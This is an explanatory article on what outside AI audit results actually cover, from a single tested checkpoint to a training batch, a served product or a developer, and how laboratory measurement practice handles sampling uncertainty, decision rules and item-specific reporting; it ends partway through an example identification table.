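# What an AI audit result refers to: a checkpoint, a training batch or a deployed product

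## What an auditor can be said to have tested

In AI auditing, people from outside AI companies examine those companies and their models. Most of this work so far concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A tester gets access to a model, gives it a prepared set of questions or tasks, scores the answers and reports a result. The developer may then cite that result in a system card, a document it publishes with a new model to describe what the model can do and how it behaves in safety tests. Customers read such results when deciding whether to buy a product, and regulators read them when deciding whether to permit its sale.

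Suppose an auditor sends a model 400 requests for help with something dangerous and judges 20 of the answers, or 5%, harmful. It is unclear what this 5% rate applies to. The auditor tested one copy of the model, in one configuration, over perhaps a week. A hospital that reads the report wants to know about the assistant it is about to license, which may run on a newer copy with different filters. A regulator may care about the company as a whole. The auditor has not yet specified what measurement science calls the measurand, the quantity they intend to measure.

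### From a training run to a product

It can be hard to say what an auditor tested because developers produce many versions of a model while training it. In pre-training, a developer trains a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The developer saves the weights at intervals, and each saved set is a checkpoint. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on example answers and on ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and declines some requests. This stage also produces checkpoints, and it can branch, because a developer can try several post-training recipes on the same pre-trained weights and compare the resulting models.

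A developer holds many related models at any moment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how outsiders should examine the leading AI companies, lists some of them: multiple checkpoints, post-training variants, internal research models, preview builds for partners, and versions fine-tuned for particular customers.

"Training batch" is a convenient name for the set of models or checkpoints that one training process has made. An auditor who tests one of them is like a factory inspector who tests one item from a production run. The name can be confusing, because machine-learning engineers use "batch" for something much smaller, the group of examples that a model processes in a single training step. An auditor who asks whether a result covers the training batch is asking whether it also applies to the other models or checkpoints from the same training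 process.

The developer eventually picks a checkpoint to release. A snapshot is a fixed, named checkpoint that a provider serves to customers or gives to a tester. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assigns each snapshot an identifier for use in its API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind an identifier never change, and Anthropic releases updated versions under new identifiers.

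Hardly anyone uses a snapshot on its own. The developer adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message) and filters that screen inputs and outputs. It may also connect tools such as web search and route different requests to different models. Numerical settings control things such as how long the model reasons before it answers. Users interact with the served system, which is the weights together with all of these additions.

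The parts around the weights can change while the weights stay the same. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company made GPT-5.2 answer about 40% faster in February 2026 by reworking the software that runs it, without changing the weights. Anthropic tells customers that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change under a fixed identifier, and that these updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. Companies other than the developer may also serve a model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns in *Best Practice*, its guidance for outside evaluators, that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. For example, one provider may accept shorter inputs than another or store the weights at lower numerical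 precision.

An alias is a product name in an interface that can point to different snapshots over time. OpenAI's chat-latest, for example, points to whichever model is in use in ChatGPT at the time. A later edition of OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) shows that the company released or updated the snapshot behind this alias four times between 28 May and 7 October 2026. A tester who recorded only "chat-latest" in May could not use that name to find the same model in October.

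A model's identifier does not always reveal whether it is an alias or a snapshot. At Anthropic, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, but claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is a snapshot, because the company dropped dates from its identifiers with that generation. Anthropic's documentation calls it a common misconception that the newer names are moving pointers.

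A product line is wider still, covering every version and variant sold under one name, across time and sales channels. OpenAI's catalogue, *Models*, has four entries under GPT-5.6: Sol for complex professional work, Terra as a cheaper middle option, Luna for high volumes at low cost, and Cyber for authorised security research. A request to "gpt-5.6" goes to Sol. An auditor can therefore test Sol, report the result in good faith as one for "GPT-5.6", and leave a customer who runs Luna with a result for a different variant. In *Silent Updates*, a study of how AI providers disclose changes after release, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) guard against this by distinguishing a family identifier such as "GPT-5", which denotes a product line, from a snapshot identifier, which denotes one unchanging artifact.

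### Where outside testers come in

Outsiders usually get access at one of two points on this path. The more common one is after release. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had the same public access as any other user. They send text to the served system and read its output, but they cannot see which component produced it. A refusal, for example, may come from the model's weights or from a filter.

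A few testers, including government institutes, get access before release. They test a candidate snapshot, sometimes with the filters switched off to see what the model itself can do. Their results apply more directly to the weights than to the product, since the developer may still change the snapshot or the filters before launch.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-5.5's safeguards before the model's release in April 2026 and found a way around them. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the version that launched, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* attributes this to a configuration issue. OpenAI said its own external testing had confirmed the fix. The institute's finding on the safeguards still concerns a configuration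 that the public did not receive.

Some proposed reporting standards address this mismatch. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state which tested versions, if any, were identical to the deployed model. If some tested versions differ from the final one, the developer should also say which of them had the full set of safeguards in place. If the final version was not tested, the developer should estimate how far its capabilities differ from those of a tested version. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, similarly asks whether the reported results came from model versions other than the released one, and what caveats should apply when someone uses those results in outside claims. A report that meets these modest requirements gives readers a much better idea of which model the 5% came from,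 but does not by itself establish whether the figure applies to any other model.

### Five things that could have the 5% rate

People who use audit results have at least five different objects in mind. The table shows what the 5% would mean for each object if the auditor had the evidence to support that reading.

| Object of the result | What it includes | What a buyer or regulator could conclude |
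|---|---|---|
| The tested item | The exact model and configuration in the test | This model, set up this way, gave harmful answers to about one in twenty requests of this kind. |
| The training batch or product type | Other models from the same training process, or other variants of the same design | An untested sibling would probably show a similar rate. |
| The model through its later versions | The named model as its developer updates it | A result from the spring still holds for the autumn version, provided the changes were small enough. |
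| The served system | Weights, system prompt, filters, tools, routing and settings | Someone who sends such requests to the product today will get a harmful answer about one time in twenty. |
| The developer | The company's models, practices and controls taken together | The company keeps harmful answers to about this level across its models, including ones that no outsider has tested. |

Claims about these five objects can extend an audit result in different ways, so the objects don't form a single scale from small to large. A claim about the training batch extends the result to sibling models, a claim about later versions extends it forward in time, and a claim about the served system extends it to software that may not have been there during the test. Evidence for one kind of extension does little to support the others. An auditor could test a hundred checkpoints from one training run,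 find a rate near 5% in all of them, and still know nothing about the filter that the developer adds at launch.

If the auditor tested the bare snapshot, and the launched product has an output filter that would have blocked 15 of the 20 harmful answers, users would have received 5 harmful answers in 400, a rate of 1.25% instead of 5%. Both figures are correct. The snapshot's 5% would matter to someone worried about stolen weights, because a thief would run the model without the filter, while the hospital would care more about the 1.25% for the served system. The served system can also have the higher rate, for example if a search tool gives the model dangerous details that it could not have supplied from its weights.

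Developers already extend results in some of these ways, and they are fairly open about it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, because Pro is the same underlying model with a setting that uses more parallel computation for each answer. OpenAI also tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially change the risk. The resulting claim is about a product type, and the developer decides where the similarity ends. The argument seems reasonable for two configurations that share their weights, but it would need much more support for Sol and Luna, which OpenAI sells as separate models.

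Results reported under one model name can also come from different versions of the model. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant in its ChatGPT release notes but kept the name. In the preview system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that its comparison scores for older models come from recent snapshots of those models and may vary slightly from the scores in earlier cards. Two cards can therefore give different scores for the same older model without either being wrong.

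Sometimes a developer tells customers that an old result may no longer hold. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later, it fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded the models' image understanding, and advised customers whose work involves images to rerun their evaluations. The model names stayed the same, but image test results from 23 September were an accurate record of a system that was replaced two days later.

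The developer differs in kind from the other four objects. The 400 answers are some evidence about the company, but they come from one product, and a company also has internal models, security arrangements and people who decide what to release. To assess all of that, an auditor will need documents and interviews as well as transcripts.

### Evaluations and audits

So far the 5% is only a measurement, and the word "audit" promises more than that. Brundage and colleagues keep the terms apart. For them an evaluation is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. An audit is a systematic examination by a qualified party, who gathers evidence in order to give assurance that stated information is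 accurate or that an organisation meets the standards that apply to it. (What they call frontier AI auditing is narrower again: it requires a third party with deep access to non-public information, and it takes in the company as well as its models.)

The invented finding becomes part of an audit once someone independent compares it with a criterion. Suppose the hospital's contract allows harmful answers to at most 8% of such requests. The auditor might write "pass" for a measured rate of 5%, after allowing for the uncertainty from running only 400 trials. A developer can run the same trials on its own model and measure the rate just as well, but the hospital has much less reason to trust a pass that the developer awards itself.

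The criterion also specifies what is being judged, which causes most of the difficulty. The contract limits what "the assistant" may do, meaning the system served for the length of the contract, but the measurement came from one snapshot in one configuration. An evaluator can report the 5% and describe carefully what was tested. An auditor who writes "pass" makes a claim about the assistant, and so also claims that the snapshot's result applies to it, which the 400 trials did not test.

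Current guidance helps with only part of this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines an evaluation as a set of tasks presented to a model, and it tells evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all relevant settings. A tester who follows that advice can usually identify the tested item, at least as far as the provider discloses it. But the guidance excludes the interpretation of results, so it gives an auditor who must reach a verdict for the hospital no rule for applying results from the tested item to the assistant.

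## How measurement practice separates an item from the batch it came from

Chemists often face the same problem as the hospital's auditor. A laboratory measures what a few heads of lettuce contain, but the customer wants to know about the whole greenhouse. Eurachem's *Measurement uncertainty arising from sampling* (2019), a guide from a European network concerned with the quality of chemical measurement, explains how to draw conclusions about the whole from a sample and how much uncertainty this adds. Historically, one organisation often took the samples and another analysed them, so the analysts knew very little about how the samples had reached them. An AI auditor who receives a snapshot from a developer is in much the same position. Eurachem's methods are mostly ordinary statistics, and they apply to checkpoints with few changes.

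### Stating whose quantity it is

The *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, the common dictionary of measurement science, defines the measurand as the quantity someone intends to measure. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology*, an article about that dictionary, explains that analysts therefore have to decide what they are going to measure and state it at the start of any publication of the result.

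Eurachem describes how a customer and an analyst can interpret the same result differently when they haven't agreed on what it refers to. A customer who reads "x ± U" for a batch of material will naturally assume that the interval describes the whole batch and allows for any unevenness in it. The analyst may have meant only the sample tested, and so left out the variation between samples. They have different measurands in mind, and the correct value of U can be much larger for the batch than for the sample. The same confusion can arise about the period a result covers, for example whether a pollutant level at a factory outlet is the level at the moment of sampling or the average over a year.

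The auditor can likewise use the 20 harmful answers in 400 to estimate at least two quantities: the harmful-answer rate of the tested checkpoint and the average rate across all checkpoints in the training batch. If the auditor has no other information, the best estimate of both is 5%, but the two estimates have different uncertainty.

Some uncertainty comes from the wording of the claim. This is called definitional uncertainty in the vocabulary, which NPL India reproduces online, and it results from limited detail in the measurand's definition. Suppose the hospital's contract limits harmful answers from "the assistant" but does not say whether that includes the output filter. The rate was 5% without the filter and 1.25% with it. More trials would not settle which rate applies, so the parties have to rewrite the contract.

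Sampling uncertainty arises when an auditor tests only some members of a population, even if the population is clearly defined. If nobody has said which saved checkpoints belong to "the training batch", the definition is incomplete. Once the developer has listed 40 checkpoints and the auditor has tested five, the remaining uncertainty comes from sampling, and testing more of them will reduce it.

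### The uncertainty budget

Laboratories calculate uncertainty with a method from the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), which Eurachem's guide follows. The analyst lists everything that could reasonably have influenced the result and estimates the size of each effect as a standard deviation. The list and its figures form the uncertainty budget. If the effects are independent, the analyst squares the figures, adds the squares and takes the square root to get the standard uncertainty, u. The analyst then multiplies u by a coverage factor k, usually 2. The result plus or minus this product is an interval that should contain the true value with about 95% confidence.

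Eurachem's simplest budget has two entries:

u = √(sampling² + analysis²)

Because the entries are squared, the larger one dominates. In Eurachem's example, a sampling uncertainty of 10 units and an analytical uncertainty of 3 combine to 10.4. If the laboratory buys better instruments and cuts the analytical uncertainty to 1, the total falls only to 10.05. In the guide's worked examples, sampling sometimes accounts for more than 90% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation). Britain's Royal Society of Chemistry warns in a technical brief that including or omitting the sampling entry can critically affect how reliable a decision is.

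One of Eurachem's examples is the measurement of nitrate in lettuce, which European rules limit to 4,500 milligrams per kilogram. Growers raise lettuces in bays of up to 20,000 heads, and the limit applies to each bay. A sampler walks a W-shaped path through the bay, picks ten heads, and sends them to a laboratory, which mashes them together and measures the mixture. To find out how much the choice of heads affects the result, samplers walked a second W in each of eight bays, with a different starting point and orientation, and the laboratory measured every mixture twice. The expanded uncertainty was 7.6% of the result for the analysis, 14.5% for the sampling and 16.4% for both together.

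In one bay, the first ten heads gave readings of 5,708 and 5,903, and the second ten gave 4,061 and 3,782. With an uncertainty of 16.4%, a reading of 5,708 puts the bay clearly over the limit, since the bottom of the interval is about 4,770. A reading of 4,061 has an interval from about 3,400 to 4,730, which includes the limit, so whether the bay could be shown to exceed it depended on where the sampler started.

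A complete uncertainty budget also includes effects that push every result in the same direction, which repetition alone will not reveal. In AI audits, one such effect comes from the judge, the person or model that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) used *ASSERT*, a Microsoft system for running audits from a written specification, to test GPT-5.5 for deception in 120 simulated conversations, and had three models judge the same transcripts. Claude Opus 4.7 judged that 80% of the conversations complied with the policy, compared with 82% for GPT-5.5 and 95% for Grok 4.3. An interval based only on the number of conversations does not account for this 15-point disagreement.

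### Measuring the spread with duplicates

An auditor who wants to make a claim about a training batch needs a figure for how much its checkpoints differ. Chemists can sometimes use theory to calculate the equivalent figure for a powder from the size, shape and density of its grains. For checkpoints, testing several and measuring how much they differ is more practical.

The second walk through the lettuce bays used what Eurachem calls the duplicate method, its simplest and probably cheapest way to estimate sampling uncertainty. The sampler takes a second sample from 10% of the targets in a survey, with a minimum of eight. A sampling target is whatever the result is meant to represent, such as one bay. The second sample follows the same written instructions, but the sampler decides again on anything they leave open. The laboratory analyses each sample twice. Differences between two analyses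 of the same sample come from noise in the laboratory's measurements, and any additional difference between the two samples comes from unevenness in the bay.

For AI models, the target could be a training batch, the sample a checkpoint, and the analysis one complete run of the test. An auditor would choose eight training batches, draw two checkpoints at random from each, and run the test twice on every checkpoint, for a total of 32 runs. Let a and b be the two results for one checkpoint. Half the average of (a − b)² across all the checkpoints estimates the variance of the test. The auditor then averages the two results for each checkpoint. Let D be the difference between the two averages in a batch. Half the average of D² across the batches estimates the variance between checkpoints from the same batch plus half the variance of the test. Subtracting half the test variance gives an estimate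 of the variance between checkpoints.

Eurachem advises taking two samples from each of 12 targets rather than three from each of eight, because this covers more of the population. An auditor with a fixed budget should therefore add training batches before adding checkpoints within a batch. If only one batch exists, all eight pairs can come from it, but the resulting estimate applies to that batch alone. Eurachem also warns against assuming that an estimate from several batches holds for the next one, which may be more or less uniform.

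Duplicate samples cannot reveal bias in how the sampler chooses, because both samples share it. This limit matters more for AI than for lettuce. If the developer supplies both checkpoints and prefers well-behaved ones, their results will agree closely, but the auditor will learn little about the other checkpoints.

The other limit concerns outliers, such as the bay with the contradictory readings in the lettuce study. That bay had a large effect on the standard deviation for sampling, which was 518 with ordinary statistics and 319 with a robust method that gives less weight to extreme values. Eurachem used the lower figure because it considered such a bay probably an anomaly in a well-controlled greenhouse. It also says not to use robust methods where apparent outliers are a normal part of the population. An AI auditor has a stronger reason for caution, because the purpose of the audit may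 be to find an unusually harmful checkpoint.

### From an interval to a verdict

The hospital needs a yes or no, so the auditor needs a decision rule. ILAC (2021), the global association for laboratory accreditation, uses the definition in the laboratory standard ISO/IEC 17025, which says that a decision rule describes how a laboratory accounts for uncertainty when it states that something meets a requirement.

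Under ISO's *Statistical methods* (2022), an international standard on checking conformity with limits, an item conforms if the whole uncertainty interval lies within the permitted range and does not conform if the whole interval lies outside it. If the interval includes the limit, the result is inconclusive. The standard also requires a clear specification of the entity being judged, and its examples include both single items and batches: a barrel of motor oil has to have a certain viscosity, while a lot of bottled frying oil has to have a certain average boiling point. The uncertainty has to include any uncertainty due to sampling.

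Under this rule, bad items are unlikely to pass, but many that are only just good enough won't pass either. Other rules distribute the risk differently. Eurachem notes that regulators generally consider it unsafe to pass material without proof that it complies, whereas a prosecutor in a drink-driving case has to prove that the driver was over the limit. If the interval includes the limit, the result proves neither compliance nor a breach. The parties should therefore agree before the test who has to prove what, because once they know the result, each will prefer the rule that favours their side.

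When a result is inconclusive, ISO recommends measuring a second time and deciding from the combined data. This gives items near the limit a better chance of passing, but it also slightly raises the chance that a bad item passes. The two rounds can use different procedures, which is useful for checkpoints. The standard has no rule for cases where the second round is also inconclusive.

### The 5% result, worked through

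Suppose the hospital wants proof that the rate of harmful answers is within its contract's limit of 8%. Let p be the measured rate (5%), n the total number of trials (400), m the number of checkpoints tested, and s the standard deviation of the true rates across the training batch. Assume s is 2 percentage points, so that most checkpoints in the batch have rates between about 1% and 9%. The coverage factor is 2.

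If the claim concerns only the tested checkpoint, the sole entry in the budget is the chance variation of 400 independent trials:

u = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.05 × 0.95/400) ≈ 1.09 points

The interval is 5% ± 2.2 points, or 2.8% to 7.2%, and the checkpoint passes. If the claim concerns the batch mean, the auditor has to add the variance between checkpoints:

u = √(s² + p(1 − p)/n) = √(2² + 1.09²) ≈ 2.28 points

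The interval widens to 5% ± 4.6 points, or 0.4% to 9.6%. This range includes the limit, so although the checkpoint passed with 20 harmful answers, the same answers don't show whether the batch passes.

The auditor could instead have run 80 of the 400 trials on each of five randomly chosen checkpoints. High and low results would then partly cancel out in the mean, and the variance between checkpoints, s², would be divided by the number of checkpoints, m. A claim about another, untested checkpoint has to allow for both the uncertainty of the mean and the full amount by which a single checkpoint may differ from the mean.

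| Trials | Claim about | Standard uncertainty u | Result with k = 2 | Verdict at a limit of 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 on one checkpoint | That checkpoint | √(p(1 − p)/n) | 5% ± 2.2 | Pass |
| 400 on one checkpoint | The batch mean | √(s² + p(1 − p)/n) | 5% ± 4.6 | Inconclusive |
| 80 on each of five | The batch mean | √(s²/m + p(1 − p)/n) | 5% ± 2.8 | Pass |
| 80 on each of five | One further checkpoint | √(s² + s²/m + p(1 − p)/n) | 5% ± 4.9 | Inconclusive |

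More trials on the same checkpoint would hardly improve the estimate of the batch mean. With a million trials, the auditor would know that checkpoint's rate almost exactly, but the interval for the batch mean would still be ± 4.0 points, which is too wide for a pass. ISO allows the auditor to change the procedure, so after an inconclusive first round, an auditor who wants to make a claim about the batch should use the second round to test other checkpoints.

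Spreading the 400 trials across five checkpoints leaves only 80 for each. If one checkpoint shows a rate of 5%, the interval for that checkpoint alone is about ± 4.9 points, and the auditor can no longer pass it. An auditor who cares mainly about the checkpoint the developer is going to release should put all 400 trials there.

No amount of testing would produce a pass for the further checkpoint. Even an auditor who knew the batch mean and spread exactly could only predict a rate of 5% ± 4 points for a random member of the batch. If the rates follow a bell curve, about 7% of the checkpoints have rates above 8%, even though the batch average passes comfortably. The average may therefore give little reassurance to buyers who receive one checkpoint each.

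These conclusions depend on the assumed spread, s. If s were below about 1 point, the 400 trials on one checkpoint would be enough to pass the whole batch on its mean. How much the distinction between item and batch matters in practice therefore depends on the measured spreads between real checkpoints.

The auditor also has to estimate s from the five measured rates, and five values give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. The true figure could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed one. Statisticians allow for this by replacing the coverage factor of 2 with a value from Student's t distribution, which is 2.78 for five values. If the observed spread matches the spread expected under the assumptions, the interval for the batch mean then widens from ± 2.8 points to ± 3.9, and the result changes from a pass to inconclusive. Testing nine checkpoints with about 44 trials each would reduce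 the interval to ± 2.9, which gives a narrow pass. The interval for one further checkpoint widens by even more, because the auditor has to separate the true spread from the noise of 80 trials, and five checkpoints are too few to do that well.

The tested checkpoint's own pass is also somewhat uncertain. If the choice of judge adds a standard uncertainty of 1.5 points, the interval for that checkpoint becomes ± 3.7 points, which includes the limit. An auditor who has no figure for the judge can at least say that in the report. ILAC suggests a disclaimer for test reports in such cases, though its sample wording concerns a missing allowance for sampling.

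### When one bad checkpoint matters

Averages are a poor guide to whether a few checkpoints in a batch are much worse than the others. An auditor worried about this can classify each checkpoint as good or defective, for instance by whether its true rate is above 8%, and ask how large the defective share might be.

If a share q of the checkpoints in a large batch is defective and an auditor draws n of them at random, the chance that all n are good is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of finding at least one defective checkpoint is 1 − (1 − q)^n. When q is 5%, the auditor needs 59 checkpoints to have a 95% chance of finding a defective one. If all 59 are good, the auditor can exclude a defective share of 5% or more with 95% confidence. With a smaller sample, the auditor can exclude only higher shares at the same confidence.

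| Checkpoints tested, all good | Defective shares excluded with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Above 95% |
| 3 | Above about 63% |
| 5 | Above about 45% |
| 10 | Above about 26% |
| 59 | Above about 5% |
| 299 | Above about 1% |

Three clean tests rule out little beyond a batch in which well over half the checkpoints are defective. If 63% of the batch were defective, an auditor would still draw three good checkpoints about one time in twenty.

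In the worked example, about 7% of the checkpoints were above the limit. An auditor would have to test 44 random checkpoints to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, which at 400 trials each means 17,600 requests. That figure is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the test never misclassifies a checkpoint. A checkpoint with a true rate of 9% would produce 32 or fewer harmful answers in 400 trials roughly a quarter of the time, and so appear to meet the 8% limit.

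Factories use similar calculations in acceptance sampling, where an inspector tests a few items to decide whether to accept a delivery. ISO cautions against using these sampling plans to show that an entity conforms to a specification, because the two activities have different objectives and treat risk differently, even though they use the same statistics. An auditor who reports "59 tested, none defective" should therefore state what share of defective items the result rules out, rather than just writing "pass".

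### A defined lot, a random draw and independence

These formulas assume that the auditor knows what the batch consists of, draws from it at random, and gets new information from every draw. All three assumptions are easier to satisfy in a greenhouse than in an AI audit.

Eurachem says to define the sampling target before designing the sampling plan. A bay of lettuce has visible edges, but the auditor of a training run has to decide which checkpoints to include. They range from those saved in the first hours, when the model can barely form a sentence, to the finished model. Including the early ones would change both the mean and the spread of the results, even though they will never be sold. A sensible target might be "every checkpoint that the developer considered for release", although the auditor would need the developer's records to identify them. Checkpoints from future training are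 outside the target, so the sampling formulas do not cover them.

The lot may also be small. If the developer saved only 20 candidates and one is defective, the share is 5%, but the auditor cannot draw a sample of 59. To have a 95% chance of finding the defective one, the auditor would have to test 19 of the 20, so with small lots it is often simpler to test everything.

Random selection is probably the hardest condition for an outsider to meet, because the developer usually chooses what the auditor gets. Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints from the batch in the worked example, measures them all accurately, and hands over the one with the lowest rate. On average its rate will be about 1.3%. The auditor can measure the 1.3% very precisely and still be wrong about the batch, whose mean is 5%. More trials do not correct this, and neither does a wider interval based on s, since both assume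 a random draw. The auditor needs a list of the candidates and the right to pick from it. (If the developer releases the same checkpoint that it handed over, the selection does no harm to a claim about that checkpoint. It only spoils the claim about the others.)

Checkpoints may not be independent of one another, and neither may trials. Checkpoints saved shortly after one another share almost all of their training, so if one is worse than the batch average, its neighbours probably are too. Suppose the auditor tests five neighbours whose deviations from the batch mean have a correlation of 0.5. They estimate the mean less precisely than two independent checkpoints would. The interval grows from ± 2.8 to ± 3.8 points, and the batch no longer passes. Sampling checkpoints from across the whole batch, or from separate training runs if the batch includes them, avoids much of the problem.

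Fogliato and colleagues make a similar point about trials. Test cases from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so the number of cases overstates the information in them and the interval may be too narrow. If the auditor's 400 requests came from 40 templates with ten variations each, and the results within a template had a correlation of 0.2, they would provide about as much information as 143 independent requests. The interval for the tested checkpoint would be ± 3.6 points, and the checkpoint too would fail.

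### The questions are also a sample

The auditor drew the 400 requests from a second population, all the requests of this kind that someone might send. A different 400 might have given a different rate.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes two quantities an evaluation can measure. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the test. Evaluators often report one percentage without saying which of the two they mean.

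Suppose, as an extreme case, that the tested checkpoint always gives a harmful answer to 20 of the 400 requests and never to the other 380. If the auditor runs the same list again, the rate will be exactly 5% again, so the rate on this list has no uncertainty. The rate on similar requests outside the list is still uncertain, and the ± 2.2 points from the worked example describes that uncertainty correctly if the 400 are a random selection. If the checkpoint instead had a 5% chance of giving a harmful answer to any request, the rate would vary by about ± 2.2 points even between runs of the same list.

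Real models fall somewhere in between, and Keller and colleagues use a statistical model to separate the two kinds of variation. NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary of the work, gives an example in which a group of language models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent when repeating a table problem than when repeating a logic problem, but the table problems varied much more in difficulty. To better estimate generalized accuracy, an evaluator therefore gains more from adding new questions to the table task and from repeating runs on the logic task.

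Repetition can therefore make a test look larger than it is. An auditor could reach 400 trials by sending 40 requests ten times each. If the checkpoint always fails on two of the 40 and never on the others, the rate is again 5%, but for similar requests in general the uncertainty is about ± 6.9 points, because the auditor has only 40 independent pieces of evidence. (At that size the bell-curve approximation is also breaking down, since the lower end of the interval would be below zero.)

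Keller and colleagues tested their methods on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. The intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy because they account for the choice of questions. NIST notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly on a particular benchmark but not on the wider population of questions. The statistical model can narrow the intervals for generalized accuracy, but it requires more assumptions about the data, some of which the evaluator can check.

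Even generalized accuracy extends only to questions similar to those in the test, and the hospital's staff may ask different ones. Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own system, which uses language models to write the test scenarios and play the user. The reported rate describes the conversations that this set-up produces. When they replaced the simulated user, Grok 4.3, with GPT-5.5, the compliance rate rose from 82% to above 90% for the same model under test. Running more conversations makes the estimate for the set-up more precise, but it does not make those conversations a sample of what real users do. To support a claim about deployment traffic, they write, an auditor has to specify that traffic as the target and supply a sampling or bridging argument that connects the audit to it.

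The hospital may be able to supply part of that argument by giving the auditor a random selection of the requests its staff have sent to an earlier assistant, with patients' details removed. Four hundred of these requests would support a claim about the hospital's own use better than 4,000 more from the auditor's generator, as long as the staff keep making the same kinds of requests.

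## The view that a result covers only the item tested

An auditor can avoid most of these sampling problems by claiming less. On the strictest view, the 5% rate applies only to the checkpoint the auditor tested, in the configuration used. Anyone who wants to apply it to something else has to justify that separately. Laboratories that test cables, toys or drinking water already report this way under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for laboratory competence.

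### What a laboratory report has to contain

PJLA's *ISO/IEC 17025:2017 Working Document* (2024), a checklist from a body that accredits laboratories, summarises the standard clause by clause. The laboratory needs a system that identifies every item unambiguously, including each part of an item it divides. When an item arrives, staff record anything unexpected about it. If they doubt that the item is suitable, they consult the customer. If the customer acknowledges the problem and still wants the test, the laboratory has to warn in its report that the problem may make the results unreliable.

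The report must identify the item, give the dates of receipt and testing, and name the method and any departures from it. It must also state that the results relate only to the items tested, calibrated or sampled. The word "sampled" leaves some room for wider claims. A laboratory that does its own sampling can report on the material it sampled if it describes how it did so and gives the information others need to work out the uncertainty. A strict auditor could therefore still say something about a training batch after drawing checkpoints from it under a written plan.

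Often the customer chooses the sample, and then the report has to state that the results apply to the sample as received. A grower who sends in ten lettuces gets a result for those ten, because the laboratory doesn't know whether they came from the best corner of the greenhouse. In an AI report, the same statement would warn readers not to treat the rate measured on a checkpoint the developer picked as the average for the batch.

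The standard also separates results from the conclusions a laboratory draws from them. "The item gave harmful answers to 20 of 400 requests" is a result. "The item meets the 8% limit" is a statement of conformity, and the laboratory must specify which results the statement covers, which requirement the item meets and which decision rule was applied. The laboratory and the customer agree on that rule beforehand, unless the requirement already contains one. "The failures seem to come mostly from requests framed as fiction" is an opinion. Only staff whom the laboratory has authorised may give opinions, and they must base them on the results.

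An auditor could make all three statements about the tested snapshot, but the hospital wants to know whether the assistant will stay within 8% for the length of the contract.

### Who decides that two products are similar

Laboratories regularly face requests of this kind. In *The Pressures of Similarity* (April 2026), A2LA, an American accreditation body, describes three. Some customers ask a laboratory to add new model numbers to a report, sometimes years after the test. Others submit one sample and want the report to list several models, which they describe as the same hardware with different labels, regional designations or firmware. The third request starts with regulators, particularly outside the United States, who require the test report to show the exact imported part number and won't accept the manufacturer's explanation of why the result applies.

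A2LA argues that laboratories should refuse to judge whether two products are similar enough for one test result to cover both. That judgement requires examining the products' design, components, configuration and operating conditions, and deciding whether any difference could affect compliance. Accreditation shows that a laboratory can run particular tests competently and report what it found, but it gives the laboratory no authority to declare products equivalent. That decision belongs to the manufacturer, who can issue a supplier's declaration of conformity, or to a certification body working under a scheme's rules.

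The laboratory can make one small concession by listing other model numbers in an annex, marked as information from the customer and kept apart from the results. A2LA is much warier of adding such numbers after the report is published, because the manufacturer may have changed components, firmware or factories since then. Readers could also take the new annex as permission to reuse an old report for a different product.

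An AI developer might make the same request of an auditor who has tested GPT-5.6 Sol, saying that Luna belongs to the same family and should appear in the report too. Following A2LA, the auditor could record the developer's claim in an annex but couldn't endorse it.

A2LA classes the extension of a result to an untested product as an opinion, an interpretation or a conformity judgement. That doesn't rule out the extension, because the standard allows laboratories to give all three under certain conditions. Laboratories must base opinions on the results obtained, which is a better reason for refusing. A test of Sol produces no results for Luna, so an opinion about Luna would have to rest on design documents and training records, which a testing laboratory doesn't normally examine.

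The strict rule also has a practical benefit, because the customer often pays for the test. If laboratories could extend results at their discretion, customers would have a reason to look for the laboratory most willing to do so. A laboratory that has to refuse every request to extend a result is easier to trust than one that decides each time how far to extend it for a paying customer.

### An identification record for an AI test

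A serial number and a photograph may be enough to identify a cable, but a record of a tested AI model has to identify its configuration as well as its weights. For the 400-request test, the record might look like this, with invented values.

| Entry | Example | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Snapshot "assist-4-0312", with a hash from the developer | The product name may point to different weights next month. |
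| Serving | Developer's own API, weights stored at 8-bit precision | Another provider may serve the same model differently. |
| Dates | 16 to 20 March 2026 | Filters and routing can change while the snapshot's name stays the same. |
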